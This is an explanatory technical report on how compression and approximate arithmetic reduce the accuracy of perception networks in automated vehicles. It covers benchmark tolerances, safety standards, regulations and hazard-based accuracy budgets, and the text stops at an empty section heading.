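# Accuracy loss from compression and approximate computing in safety-critical deep networks, with autonomous driving as the main case

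## How perception networks are made smaller and cheaper

An automated vehicle finds other cars, pedestrians, lanes and free space with perception networks, which are deep neural networks that take in camera images and lidar (laser ranging) and radar measurements. A trained network is essentially a long list of numbers, called weights, and running it means multiplying those weights by the incoming data. A car's computer often cannot run the original trained network fast enough or on the power available. Engineers therefore remove some of the weights (pruning), store and compute the numbers with fewer bits (quantisation), or run the network on circuits that use less energy but multiply slightly inaccurately (approximate arithmetic). Pruning and quantisation are together called compression. Each method changes the network's outputs, so engineers have to weigh the saving against new errors on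 the road.

Automotive chips range from 5 to 1,000 trillion operations a second (TOPS) and draw from tens to hundreds of watts, according to *MLPerf Automotive* (Shojaei, Djurdjevic and colleagues, 2025). At the top end, NVIDIA (2025) lists 1,000 TOPS and 350 watts for the developer kit of its DRIVE AGX Thor platform. XHEART's X7 Ultra, launched in October 2026, delivers 700 TOPS, according to Gasgoo's *XHEART Officially Launches Large-Model Chip X7 Ultra With 700 TOPS Compute Power* (2026). *A Survey on Approximate Edge AI for Energy Efficient Autonomous Driving Services* (Katare, Perino and colleagues, 2023) estimates that computing units use 63 to 77% of the automation equipment's energy, compared with 6 to 11% for the cameras.

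Cameras on autonomous vehicles produce more data per second than those used to record research datasets. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), a public dataset of driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, was recorded with six cameras of 1600 × 900 pixels, each taking 12 images a second, or about 104 million pixels a second in all. A single 8-megapixel camera, a type already on the market, produces more than that at 15 images a second. The robotaxi company Waymo uses 13 cameras in its sixth-generation system (Waymo, 2024) and has since described a 17-megapixel sensor as the core of its vision system (Waymo, 2026).

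Uncompressed networks can be too slow for high-resolution camera images. Shojaei and colleagues timed two older, fairly small networks on 3840 × 2160 images, using a V100, a data-centre graphics processor. In 99.9% of runs, SSD, which draws boxes around objects, took up to 592 milliseconds per image, and DeepLabv3+, which labels every pixel, took up to 1,728 milliseconds. A camera that takes 15 images a second produces a new one every 67 milliseconds. On the newer H100, also a data-centre processor, the figure for SSD fell to 102–107 milliseconds, which is still too slow for that camera.

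### What a layer computes

A network consists of layers, and each layer of many small units called neurons. Armeniakos, Zervakis and colleagues (2022), in *Hardware Approximate Techniques for Deep Neural Network Accelerators*, write the output of one neuron as a weighted sum passed through a simple function:

y = Φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₘxₘ + b)

The x values are activations, which are the outputs of the previous layer or, for the first layer, the sensor data. The w values are the weights, b is a constant offset, and Φ is the activation function. The most common choice for Φ is ReLU, which replaces negative results with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

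A neuron has the weights 0.82, −0.41 and 0.03 and no offset. If its input activations are 1.0, 0.5 and 2.0, the weighted sum is 0.82 − 0.205 + 0.06 = 0.675, which ReLU leaves unchanged. The methods below all change how this sum is computed.

In a convolutional layer, the standard kind for images, a small block of weights called a filter slides across the image and computes a weighted sum of the values it covers at each position. Each filter detects one feature wherever it appears, and its results form one channel of the layer's output. Armeniakos and colleagues note that recent convolutional networks need tens of billions of multiply-accumulate operations, each consisting of one multiplication and one addition.

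### Pruning

Pruning sets weights judged to contribute little to zero. In the neuron above, the obvious candidate is the weight of 0.03. Removing it lowers the sum from 0.675 to 0.615, or about 9%. A weight's size is only a rough guide to its importance, because the error from removing it is the weight times its activation. If an input raised the third activation from 2 to 20, removing the same weight would cause an error of 0.6. Sparsity is the share of weights that pruning has removed, here one third.

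In *Approximate Computing Survey, Part II*, Leon, Hanif and colleagues (2023) describe the usual pruning procedure as removing a small percentage of the weights, training the rest for a few more rounds to recover accuracy, and repeating. Pruning is called unstructured when any individual weight can be removed. It can shrink the file a great deal, but it leaves zeros scattered among the remaining weights, and most processors are not built to skip them. A chip may also have to unpack the compressed weights before using them, which takes time. Leon and colleagues therefore warn that unstructured pruning is not guaranteed to save energy or reduce delay without hardware designed for it.

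Structured pruning removes whole filters or channels and leaves a smaller, ordinary network that any chip can run faster. In a layer with 64 filters, each covering 3 × 3 positions in 64 input channels, each filter has 576 weights and the layer has 36,864. Removing 16 filters leaves 27,648 weights. The next layer then receives 48 channels instead of 64, so each of its 3 × 3 filters shrinks from 576 weights to 432. Structured pruning is less selective than removing individual weights, since a filter that is mostly dispensable may still contain a few weights that matter. Intermediate forms remove weights in small groups sized to suit the processor.

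### Quantisation

Training normally uses 32-bit floating-point numbers. Quantisation replaces them with integers of fewer bits and a shared scale. In the notation of Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2021), in *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization*, slightly simplified, a value v becomes an n-bit integer q, and the network then works as if v were v̂:

q = clamp(round(v / s) + z, 0, 2ⁿ − 1)

v̂ = s · (q − z)

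The scale s is the distance between neighbouring representable values. The zero-point z is the integer that represents real zero exactly. Clamping, or clipping, moves any value outside the integer range to the nearest end of that range. For weights, engineers often set z to zero and use signed integers, which run from −128 to 127 at 8 bits and from −8 to 7 at 4 bits.

Suppose the largest weight in the example neuron's layer is 0.889. Dividing it by 127 gives a scale of 0.007 for 8 bits, and dividing it by 7 gives 0.127 for 4 bits. These scales give the following values for the three weights.

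| Original weight | 8-bit integer | Value in use | 4-bit integer | Value in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 117 | 0.819 | 6 | 0.762 |
| −0.41 | −59 | −0.413 | −3 | −0.381 |
| 0.03 | 4 | 0.028 | 0 | 0 |

With the same activations as before, the neuron's output falls from 0.675 to 0.6685 at 8 bits, an error of 1%, and to 0.5715 at 4 bits, an error of 15%. At 4 bits the smallest weight rounds to zero, so coarse quantisation also prunes the network.

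Rounding can shift a value by at most half the scale, but clipping has no such limit. Widening the grid's range reduces clipping but increases rounding error, so choosing the range is a large part of quantising well. If the layer also contained one outlying weight of 3.0, the 4-bit grid above would clip it to 0.889. Stretching the grid to reach 3.0 would avoid that, but would make the steps more than three times as large for every other weight.

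Reducing weights and activations from 32 to 8 bits cuts their memory use by a factor of 4 and the computation needed for multiplications by a factor of 16, according to Nagel and colleagues. Chip makers' headline speeds assume this kind of reduction. NVIDIA quotes its 1,000 TOPS for 8-bit integers, and up to 2,000 trillion operations a second for 4-bit floating-point numbers. A network left at 32 bits cannot reach either speed. Engineers write the bit widths in shorthand, so W4A8 means 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations.

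There are two ways to quantise a network. Post-training quantisation (PTQ) converts a finished network without retraining it. The weights are already known, but the activations depend on the input, so engineers usually run a small calibration set through the network to find the activations' range. Quantisation-aware training (QAT) simulates the rounding while training or fine-tuning the network, so that the weights settle at values where rounding reduces accuracy less. QAT needs the training data, the training code and much more computation than PTQ, and is worth the effort mainly at low bit widths.

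PTQ at 8 bits usually comes close to the original accuracy, but the loss depends on how the network is converted, so bit width alone is a poor guide to it. When Nagel and colleagues converted MobileNetV2, a small image classifier, to 8 bits with the simplest method, the share of test images it classified correctly fell from 71.72% to 0.12%, about the same as guessing. Accuracy fell because the weights of different channels had very different ranges but had to share one scale. Rescaling neighbouring layers to even out the ranges, and then shifting some large offsets into the next layer, restored accuracy to 70.92% without retraining.

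### Approximate arithmetic

Pruning gives the processor fewer numbers to multiply and quantisation makes them less precise, but the processor still multiplies them correctly. An approximate multiplier leaves the numbers unchanged but sometimes gives the wrong product, because its designers have left out part of the circuit.

*A Survey on Approximate Multiplier Designs for Energy Efficiency* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a multiplier for two 2-bit numbers, each from 0 to 3. Only one of the 16 possible input pairs, 3 × 3 = 9, needs a fourth output bit. If the circuit returns 7 for that pair, three output bits are enough and the design needs 37.5% fewer gates. Designers can build larger multipliers from such blocks, but the error grows with the multiplier's size. In a 4-bit multiplier made of four of these blocks, 15 × 15 comes out as 175 instead of 225.

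This block never overestimates. If all 16 pairs were equally common, its average error, called the multiplier bias, would be −0.125 per product. Bias matters because a layer adds up so many products. Over the 576 products of the filter described earlier, a bias of −0.125 produces an expected shortfall of 72, at least where the products have the same sign, whereas errors spread evenly above and below zero would largely cancel. John Mitchell's 1962 design has the same defect. It adds approximate logarithms instead of multiplying, gives 8 for 3 × 3, and never overestimates. Several later designs add a correction that brings the average error near zero but uses some extra chip area and power.

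Approximate multipliers affect less of a neural-network accelerator system's energy use than smaller number formats or fewer weights do, because they do not reduce traffic to main memory. That memory accounts for 30 to 80% of the system's energy use, according to earlier research cited by Armeniakos and colleagues.

### How accuracy is scored

Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the network ranks the correct class highest. Researchers use it for image classification, often on CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, or on ImageNet, which has about 1.5 million larger images in 1,000 classes. An 8-megapixel camera image has about 8,000 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image.

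Detection needs a different score, because a detector can both miss real objects and report ones that do not exist. Precision is the share of reported objects that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector reports. Average precision summarises the trade-off between them as the detector's confidence threshold varies, and mean average precision (mAP) averages it over object classes. In nuScenes, a detection counts as correct if its centre is close enough to the true centre, measured along the ground, and Caesar and colleagues average the result over limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. A small difference in these scores can correspond to many objects. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) counts roughly 122,000 objects in the validation part of nuScenes, so missing another 1% of them would mean about 1,200 more missed objects.

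The nuScenes detection score (NDS) combines mAP with five average errors, for position, size, heading, speed and attributes such as whether a pedestrian is sitting or standing. Written out, as in *Bandwidth-adaptive Cloud-Assisted 360-Degree 3D Perception for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), it is

NDS = (5 · mAP + Σ (1 − min(1, e))) / 10

where the sum runs over the five errors e. Half the score is thus mAP, and a fall of two points in mAP alone moves NDS by one. The errors cover only the objects that the detector found, so a network that loses its hardest detections can, in principle, improve on that half of the score.

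For networks that also plan a path, researchers report trajectory error, which is the distance in metres between the planned positions and the human driver's actual positions, usually averaged over the next few seconds.

Losses in these scores can be given in percentage points or as a share of the original score, and the two are easy to confuse. MobileNetV2's fall from 71.72% to 70.92% is a loss of 0.8 percentage points, or 1.1% of its original accuracy. It would meet a limit of one percentage point but not a requirement to keep 99% of the original accuracy. The two figures differ more when scores are low, as they are in 3D detection, where a fall in mAP from 0.40 to 0.39 is a loss of one percentage point but 2.5% of the original score.

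### Why a late answer is an error

Leaving a network uncompressed can also be risky, because it may take longer to process each image. Li, Wang and Ramanan (2020) pointed out in *Towards Streaming Perception* that the world has changed by the time a network finishes with an image. If processing takes 200 milliseconds, an oncoming car at 50 kilometres an hour moves 2.8 metres in that time, enough to fail the 2-metre limit in nuScenes even if the network located it perfectly in the image. The vehicle must also rely on each result until the next one is ready, so its information can be up to twice as old as the processing time.

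Ordinary benchmarks ignore how long a detector takes to produce a result. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Latency-aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving*, rescored several camera-based detectors against the scene as it stood when each result was used. On a fast desktop graphics card, uncompressed BEVFormer produced 2.4 results a second and reached an mAP of 0.310. On a slow card, the same model produced 0.3 results a second and its mAP was 0.074. Part of the fall comes from BEVFormer's use of earlier images, which arrived at intervals unlike those in its training, but that also happened because the card was slow. NDS fell much less, from 0.452 to 0.311, which is a reason not to rely on it alone.

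Faster execution can recover some of the accuracy lost to delay. On a Jetson AGX Orin, a processor for embedded use, Peng and colleagues ran a baseline detector through TensorRT, NVIDIA's software for faster execution, and its mAP rose from 0.304 to 0.334. Compression that lowers accuracy by a point or two on an ordinary benchmark could therefore still make a vehicle's detections more accurate in use, if it removes enough delay. Their own method, which predicts where each object will have moved by the time the result is used, reached 0.353 on the same hardware without any acceleration. The benefit of speed is also limited, because they found little difference between consecutive images above about 12 images a second. If a network already keeps up with its cameras, further compression saves energy or frees the chip for other work, but it no longer reduces delay enough to justify the loss of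 accuracy.

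## Setting the loss that can be accepted

An accuracy budget is the largest loss of accuracy that engineers will accept in return for a faster or cheaper network. They should set it before compressing the network, because a team that sees the score first can easily accept whatever its tools delivered. If post-training quantization (PTQ) cannot meet the budget, the team must retrain the network, use more bits or find a larger chip.

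### The MLPerf Automotive tolerances

MLPerf Automotive, the source of the SSD and DeepLabv3+ timings given earlier, is a public starting point for setting an acceptable loss. Chip makers run the same networks on their own hardware and submit the speeds. A result counts only if the network keeps a stated share of the original 32-bit version's accuracy on the benchmark's dataset. Shojaei and colleagues set five such relative tolerances.

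| Network | Task | Intended automation level | Accuracy to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | Boxes around objects in one image | Below 3 | 99.9% |
| DeepLabv3+ | A label for every pixel | Up to 3 | 99.9% |
| BEVFormer-tiny | 3D detection from six cameras | 3 and above | 99% |
| UniAD | Perception, prediction and planning in one network | 4 and above | 99% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Language model for infotainment | None | 95% |

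SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines the levels of driving automation. A human driver supervises constantly up to level 2 and takes over on request at level 3. From level 4 up, the system does not rely on anyone taking over.

In the closed division, which exists to compare chips fairly, everyone runs the same networks and may use PTQ but not QAT or any other retraining. The open division allows retraining and different networks. Carmakers can also retrain their networks, so one that misses the 99% limit after PTQ might still meet it after QAT.

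Shojaei and colleagues write that they wanted to "balance stringent automotive safety requirements with empirical feasibility", and they set the limits largely by what was feasible. NVIDIA's published versions of BEVFormer and UniAD, which mixed 8-bit integers with 16-bit floating-point numbers, kept more than 99% but less than 99.9% of the 32-bit accuracy on nuScenes, so the group chose 99% for these models. For the convolutional networks, SSD and DeepLabv3+, earlier research and the group's own experiments indicated that PTQ could keep 99.9%. The language model was the only one whose limit was loosened because its errors are less dangerous.

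The looser driving limit therefore applies to the networks meant for the most automated vehicles. BEVFormer and UniAD contain transformers, which tend to lose more accuracy at 8 bits than convolutional networks do. This explains the extra allowance, but it is no reason to think their errors do less harm. Buyers can require higher accuracy. *MLPerf Automotive Benchmarks*, the documentation from MLCommons, the consortium that runs the benchmark, lists high-accuracy variants of the SSD, DeepLabv3+ and BEVFormer-tiny tests with a limit of 99.9%.

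The choice of limit also matters outside the benchmark, because Shojaei and colleagues report strong signs that companies are starting to use these tests when they request quotations for automotive chips. The group plans to add scores for rare objects, difficult objects and how errors cluster in time.

### What the tolerances allow

The permitted drops are percentages of the reference scores, but they are easier to judge as absolute numbers. These can be calculated for three of the networks, because MLCommons publishes their reference scores. The score for DeepLabv3+ is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, this is the number of pixels shared by the prediction and the true label, divided by the number covered by either. The results are then averaged over the classes.

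| Network | Reference score | Lowest passing score | Permitted drop | Drop as a share of the gap to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 0.7179 mAP | 0.7172 | 0.0007 | 0.25% |
| DeepLabv3+ | 0.9244 mIoU | 0.9234 | 0.0009 | 1.2% |
| BEVFormer-tiny | 0.2684 mAP | 0.2657 | 0.0027 | 0.37% |
| BEVFormer-tiny | 0.3788 NDS | 0.3751 | 0.0038 | 0.61% |

The last column compares the permitted loss with the errors that the uncompressed network makes. By that measure DeepLabv3+ has the loosest limit, although its tolerance of 99.9% looks ten times stricter than BEVFormer-tiny's. Losing a fixed percentage of the score causes a larger relative increase in errors when the network is more accurate. For example, a network with 99.9% recall misses one object in 1,000, and it could miss almost two if it had to keep only 99.9% of that recall.

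For weaker networks, the compression loss is tiny compared with the errors they make before compression. BEVFormer-tiny's mAP of 0.27 does not mean that it finds only 27% of objects, but it is far below what a driverless car would need. Design choices can affect accuracy far more than a compression loss of this size. When Shojaei and colleagues adapted SSD to their high-resolution images, they raised its mAP from 0.6483 to 0.7141 by changing its box sizes and detection layers. That gain is about 90 times the loss that the benchmark then allows for compression. They did not improve the network further because a speed test needs only a representative one.

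A relative tolerance cannot establish that a compressed network is good enough, because a network that keeps 99.9% of an inadequate original's accuracy is still inadequate. A budget needs a minimum score for the compressed network as well as a maximum loss. The maximum loss remains useful even when the network scores well above the minimum, because engineers have usually tuned the tracking and braking software to the original network's errors, and compression can introduce errors where the software is not tuned to handle them.

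### Why an average budget is not enough

Overall recall pools all objects, so common classes dominate it. If a class makes up a share p of the objects and every other class is unaffected, then

loss in the class = overall loss / p

Suppose a test set has 10,000 objects, of which 100 are people in wheelchairs. A fall of 0.1 percentage points in overall recall means ten more missed objects. If all ten are people in wheelchairs, recall for that class has fallen by 10 points. Gains in other classes can hide an even larger fall. If recall for all other objects rose by 0.1 points, recall for people in wheelchairs could fall by almost 20 points with the same overall loss. Experiments have shown that compression losses concentrate in particular classes.

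Giving this class its own loss limit is simpler than tightening the overall limit, which would be impractical. To keep the class from losing more than one point, the team would have to hold the overall loss to 0.01 points, or one object in 10,000, and even then gains in other classes could offset a larger loss in this one.

Mean average precision (mAP) gives rare classes the same weight as common ones, but a large loss in one class can still go unnoticed. With ten classes, the 0.0027 drop in mAP allowed for BEVFormer-tiny could come entirely from one class, whose average precision would then fall by 0.027. mAP also does not distinguish a pedestrian 15 metres ahead from one 45 metres away, or day from night. Even with a loss limit for each class, a larger loss at one distance could go undetected.

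A class budget also has to be large enough to check. By a standard rule of thumb, after n trials with no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence is roughly 3/n. If a network finds 1,000 objects of a class before compression and still finds all of them afterwards, the true share of newly missed objects could therefore be as high as about 0.3%. Checking a budget of 0.1% takes about 3,000 objects with no new misses. A class with a 1% share of the nuScenes validation set has only about 1,200 objects, and they amount to fewer than 1,200 separate trials because many are the same object in successive images.

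### What the safety standards cover

Three International Organization for Standardization (ISO) documents are relevant to a carmaker's case that a perception network is safe, but none specifies what share of its accuracy the network must keep after compression.

ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which it defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from "malfunctioning behaviour" of electrical and electronic systems. Its numerical targets, such as fewer than 10⁻⁸ random hardware failures an hour for the most critical functions, apply to components that break. They do not cover a quantised network that misses a pedestrian because of rounding, since the network is working as designed on a chip with no fault.

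ISO 21448 covers such cases because it addresses the safety of the intended functionality, which ISO (2022) defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies", including those of AI algorithms. If a correct 4-bit conversion leaves too little precision to detect a cyclist, the problem is a performance insufficiency under ISO 21448, whereas a bug in the conversion software that assigns the wrong scale to a layer is a systematic fault under ISO 26262. Similarly, the designed-in errors of an approximate multiplier are an insufficiency, while a broken transistor is a fault.

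ISO 21448 requires acceptance criteria but does not supply them. A criterion may be qualitative or quantitative, and one example in the standard is one accident per X kilometres, with X unspecified. The order of the clauses is still useful for deciding how much accuracy loss to accept. The carmaker specifies the criteria for the remaining risk in clause 6, before analysing the system's weaknesses in clause 7 and defining the validation strategy in clause 9.

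ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) describes properties of AI systems that a carmaker can use to argue that there is no unreasonable risk. It concentrates on machine learning in general and, according to its scope, "does not focus on the details of any specific AI methods". The contents list of a 2024 ISO draft includes a section on metrics, measurements and threshold design, followed by one on deriving safety requirements. A limit on accuracy loss from compression would fit there, but the carmaker has to supply the figure.

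The published scopes of the three documents do not mention compression, but they are relevant to changes made to a model after training. ISO 21448 has a clause on modifications that reduce risk, after which the carmaker updates the information it used for specification and design. Compression usually has another purpose, but it also changes how the network performs, so there is no good reason to exempt it from the same repeat analysis. ISO/PAS 8800 names the trained model as one of the AI elements it covers. If engineers quantise that model after testing it, the test results are for a different model from the one that runs in the car.

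All three documents are due to change. ISO marked ISO 21448 "to be revised" in October 2025 and ISO/PAS 8800 in February 2026. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 is still current, but in March 2026 ISO was preparing a successor that also covers alterations to systems already released for production. UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) gave 2027 as the earliest likely date for the new edition.

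### The law in late 2026

Regulators have also avoided setting a detection score. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations approved the first global rules for automated driving systems in June 2026. Manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human driver. The session record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) has Japan's representative saying at a March meeting that the drafts rely more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring in use than on strict pass/fail criteria. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough. Proposed guidance collected by GlobalAutoRegs would let manufacturers choose how to define the competent driver, with no approach presumed better than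 another. A compression budget would then be part of the manufacturer's own argument.

Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes two parallel texts, a UN Regulation and a Global Technical Regulation. The UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, including EU members, Japan and South Korea. The United States, China and Canada can use the Global Technical Regulation as a template for national rules. Both texts cover level 3 and above and exclude ordinary driver assistance. The UN Regulation was not in force in early December 2026. United Nations (2026) notified countries of the draft on 30 July, and the draft counts as adopted six months later unless more than a fifth of them object.

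The United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving in May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. In January, NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, had asked for comments on the global draft in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), including on how the draft might relate to future domestic rules. China's representative told a UN working party the same month that China was preparing a national regulation that follows the global draft but adds more detailed provisions.

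The European Union's rules for some driverless vehicles, such as shuttles on fixed routes, come closest to setting a numerical limit. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the manufacturer defines the acceptance criteria, taking into account accident data, careful human driving and the state of the art. A footnote suggests an indicative figure for the whole system of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, or one fatality per ten million hours. The manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the result is free of unreasonable risk. The regulation names false and missed detections among the hazards to control.

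It also affects later changes. A newly compressed network sent to cars already on the road is a software update, and the manufacturer's update process must comply with a separate UN regulation. When the driving system records an event such as a collision, the record must include the software version in use. Investigators could therefore tell which version of a network was running if the manufacturer gives each compressed version its own identifier.

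*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (March 2026) added tests for automated parking that resemble a budget for a single kind of object. The manufacturer specifies the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. Testers place an object of that size behind curves, on ramps and in parking spaces, and the approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria. A compressed network that no longer detects the object would fail, even if its average score were high.

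### Deriving a budget from hazards

A budget derived from hazards starts with an acceptable rate of harm and works back to the network. In the terms of ISO 21448, some condition, such as fog, triggers a weakness in the network. The resulting wrong output leads to dangerous behaviour of the vehicle, either alone or together with errors in other components. For a pedestrian crossing the road, a simple version of the calculation is

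m = A / (E · b · f)

Here m is the highest acceptable probability that the network fails to detect the pedestrian in time. A is the number of deaths per hour that the manufacturer allots to this hazard, and E is the number of encounters per hour in which the car must brake to avoid a collision. The factor b is the probability that no other sensor or system makes the car brake when the network fails, and f is the probability that the collision is fatal.

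Suppose the manufacturer takes the EU's indicative 10⁻⁷ deaths an hour and allots a tenth of it to this hazard, so that A is 10⁻⁸. The other values here are invented for illustration: one such encounter every 100 hours, a backup that fails one time in 100, and one death in every ten collisions. Then

m = 10⁻⁸ / (0.01 · 0.01 · 0.1) = 0.001

The network is allowed to fail in at most one encounter in 1,000. If the uncompressed network already fails in 0.6 per 1,000, compression may add up to 0.4 per 1,000. If it already fails in 1.2 per 1,000, the network would be unacceptable even if compression added no failures.

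The easiest input to get wrong is b, because a lidar may fail one time in 100 overall but far more often in fog that also makes the camera fail. If b is 0.1 in fog, the permitted failure rate there drops to one in 10,000. Compressing both the camera and lidar networks could also raise b, which is a reason to set their accuracy-loss limits jointly.

#### From encounters to distances

Detection also has to come early enough, and the EU regulation provides figures for that. It requires a driverless vehicle at up to 60 kilometres an hour to avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at no more than 5 kilometres an hour. For road users who enter the vehicle's lane, it gives the time to collision above which the vehicle must avoid hitting them:

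t = v / (2β) + ρ + τ / 2

The relative speed v is in metres per second, and β is the maximum deceleration, normally 6 m/s². The delay ρ before braking starts is 0.1 seconds, and the brakes then take a time τ, normally 0.3 seconds, to reach full force. Multiplying t by v gives the distance at which the vehicle must begin to react. The table also includes a hypothetical wet road on which the vehicle can brake at only 4 m/s². The last column is for another vehicle cutting in front of a shuttle with standing passengers, where the regulation uses gentler braking of 2.4 m/s² and a τ of 0.12 seconds.

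| Relative speed | Dry road | Wet road (hypothetical) | Standing passengers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 4.0 m | 5.2 m | 7.3 m |
| 40 km/h | 13.1 m | 18.2 m | 27.5 m |
| 60 km/h | 27.3 m | 38.9 m | 60.5 m |

In one example, a network can detect a pedestrian from 40 metres away and processes ten images a second, taking 0.1 seconds for each. At 60 kilometres an hour, the car moves 1.7 metres between images. On a dry road, it must react by the time the pedestrian is 27.3 metres away, so the last useful image is taken at about 29 metres. That leaves at least six images in which to detect the pedestrian.

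Suppose that compression raises the share of images in which the network misses such a pedestrian from 10% to 12%. If the misses were independent and one detection were enough to trigger braking, the probability of missing the pedestrian in all six images would rise from one in a million to three in a million, far below the limit of one in 1,000 calculated above. If instead the network missed the pedestrian either in all six images or in none, for example because of a dark coat, that probability would rise from 10% to 12%, far above the limit. Real sequences fall somewhere between these extremes, and recall per image is not enough to determine where. The budget should therefore apply to whole encounters rather than single images.

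On the wet road the car must react by the time the pedestrian is 38.9 metres away. The last useful image therefore comes at about 40.6 metres, when the pedestrian is still too far away for this network to detect. The car would have to drive more slowly or use a network with a longer range. A range of 45 metres would give it at least two useful images, but compression that shortened the range to 40 metres would remove all of them. A loss confined to small, distant objects might barely affect recall over all distances, yet on this road it would leave no safety margin.

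Late detection matters even when a collision is unavoidable. If a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstacle, the EU regulation requires the car to cut its impact speed by at least 20 kilometres an hour. A car braking fully slows by about 2.2 kilometres an hour every tenth of a second, so each additional image in which the network misses the pedestrian can raise the impact speed by that amount.

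#### Turning the calculation into a set of limits

Repeating the calculation for each object class, distance and condition gives separate limits. A pedestrian 30 metres ahead at night would get a strict limit, and a parked car at 80 metres in a side street a loose one. False alarms need limits too, because sudden braking for a pedestrian who is not there can cause a rear-end collision. At ten images a second, a network processes 36,000 images an hour, so a false pedestrian in 0.01% of them would mean 3.6 false alarms an hour before any filtering. Engineers should measure both missed objects and false alarms at the confidence threshold the vehicle will use, whereas mAP combines results from many thresholds.

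Setting a separate limit for every combination of class, distance and condition soon becomes unmanageable. Ten classes, four distance bands and five conditions make 200 combinations, and at 3,000 encounters each, checking a limit of one in 1,000 would take 600,000 encounters. If an acceptable network had a 5% chance of failing each check, it would fail about ten of the 200 by chance. Teams need to merge combinations that lead to the same hazard and reserve strict limits for the few in which a miss would be hardest to correct. Most of the encounters would still have to come from test tracks and simulation, because with one relevant encounter every 100 hours, collecting 3,000 on the road would take 300,000 hours.

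### When a fixed percentage is enough

A hazard-based budget depends on estimates that may be wrong by a factor of ten, and a team under pressure can adjust them until the compressed network passes. A fixed limit on percentage accuracy loss is harder to manipulate. It also suits chip makers, who cannot calculate E or b because they do not know which sensors, speeds and roads a carmaker will choose. It lets buyers compare chips on equal terms, and it catches botched conversions such as the simplest 8-bit version of MobileNetV2.

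A percentage limit can also reject a network that would make the vehicle safer, because it does not measure delay. A quantised detector that lost 1.5% of its mAP on still images would fail a 99% limit even if its speed more than made up for the loss on the road. The same limit would pass a network that missed a tenth of the wheelchair users detected by the original.

Percentage thresholds are therefore best used for comparing chips and screening conversions, at 99.9% where PTQ can reach it. The decision to put a network on the road should rest on the hazard limits, tested with delay included. A network that fails any of these limits should not be released, even if it passes the percentage threshold. If it misses only the percentage threshold, engineers should investigate before rejecting it.

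## Why losses can grow with network depth and data

The accuracy loss measured on a small network or dataset may be a poor guide to the loss on a larger one. Rounding errors can accumulate from layer to layer. This follows from simple arithmetic, and researchers have measured it in language models. Harder tasks can leave a network with less spare capacity and smaller margins between possible answers, so the same error changes more answers. Part of this argument is mathematical, but few studies have measured the effect directly. More training data may also pack more information into each weight, so that rounding destroys more of it. Researchers proposed this conjecture to explain a trend in language models, but later experiments traced much of the trend to the way training ends.

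### How errors build up from layer to layer

A compressed layer receives slightly wrong activations from the layer before it and adds an error of its own. In the simplest model, each layer multiplies the incoming error by a gain g and adds one unit:

eₗ₊₁ = g · eₗ + 1

If the error starts at zero, it is (gᴸ − 1) / (g − 1) after L layers, or L if g is 1. The table shows this error for 18 and 50 layers, the depths of two widely used ResNet image classifiers.

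| Gain per layer | 18 layers, errors aligned | 50 layers, errors aligned | 18 layers, errors independent | 50 layers, errors independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 12 | 18 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 18 | 50 | 4.2 | 7.1 |
| 1.05 | 28 | 209 | 6.8 | 36 |

If each layer adds one unit of error and multiplies the error it receives by a gain of 0.95, older errors shrink and the total stays below 20 units at any depth. At a gain of 1.05, the first layer's one unit grows to about 11 by the fiftieth layer, so the early layers contribute most of the final error.

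The "aligned" columns assume that every layer's error pushes in the same direction. Independent errors partly cancel because their variances add, so 50 independent unit errors at a gain of 1 come to about √50, or 7 units. Real errors can be a mix of the two. *Activation Outliers in Transformer Quantization* (2026) derives both cases for transformers, the type of network behind language models and detectors such as BEVFormer. Random errors grow through their variances, while a systematic bias, for example from a badly chosen scale, keeps accumulating with depth. The bias of an approximate multiplier could accumulate in the same way.

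#### Residual connections and normalisation

Most modern networks have residual connections, which add the output of a block (a small group of layers) to its input. An error in the input therefore passes on in full, along with any error it causes in the block's output. If the block multiplies an error by at most K, the total error grows by a factor of at most 1 + K. *Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) multiplies these factors to derive a worst-case bound for a whole network. Setting K = 0.05 gives the bottom row of the table.

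The bound can never fall below 1, so it cannot show whether errors shrink as they pass through the network, which they may do in practice. If a block cancels 5% of an incoming error, for example, the true gain is 0.95. A worst-case bound like this is useful as a guarantee but predicts the actual error poorly. *Layerwise Error Attribution for Fast and Robust Mixed-Precision Post-Training Quantization* (2026) contrasts such bounds with probabilistic analyses, which track the typical error.

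Normalisation layers rescale activations to keep them in a similar range. Batch normalisation, the usual kind in convolutional networks, divides each channel by a fixed number once training is over, so it scales the error and the signal equally. Transformers recalculate the scale for every input, which removes an error that makes all activations larger or smaller by the same factor, but not one that changes their proportions. Normalisation can therefore stop the absolute error from exploding, but the error relative to the signal, which is what affects later layers, may still grow.

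### Measured gains

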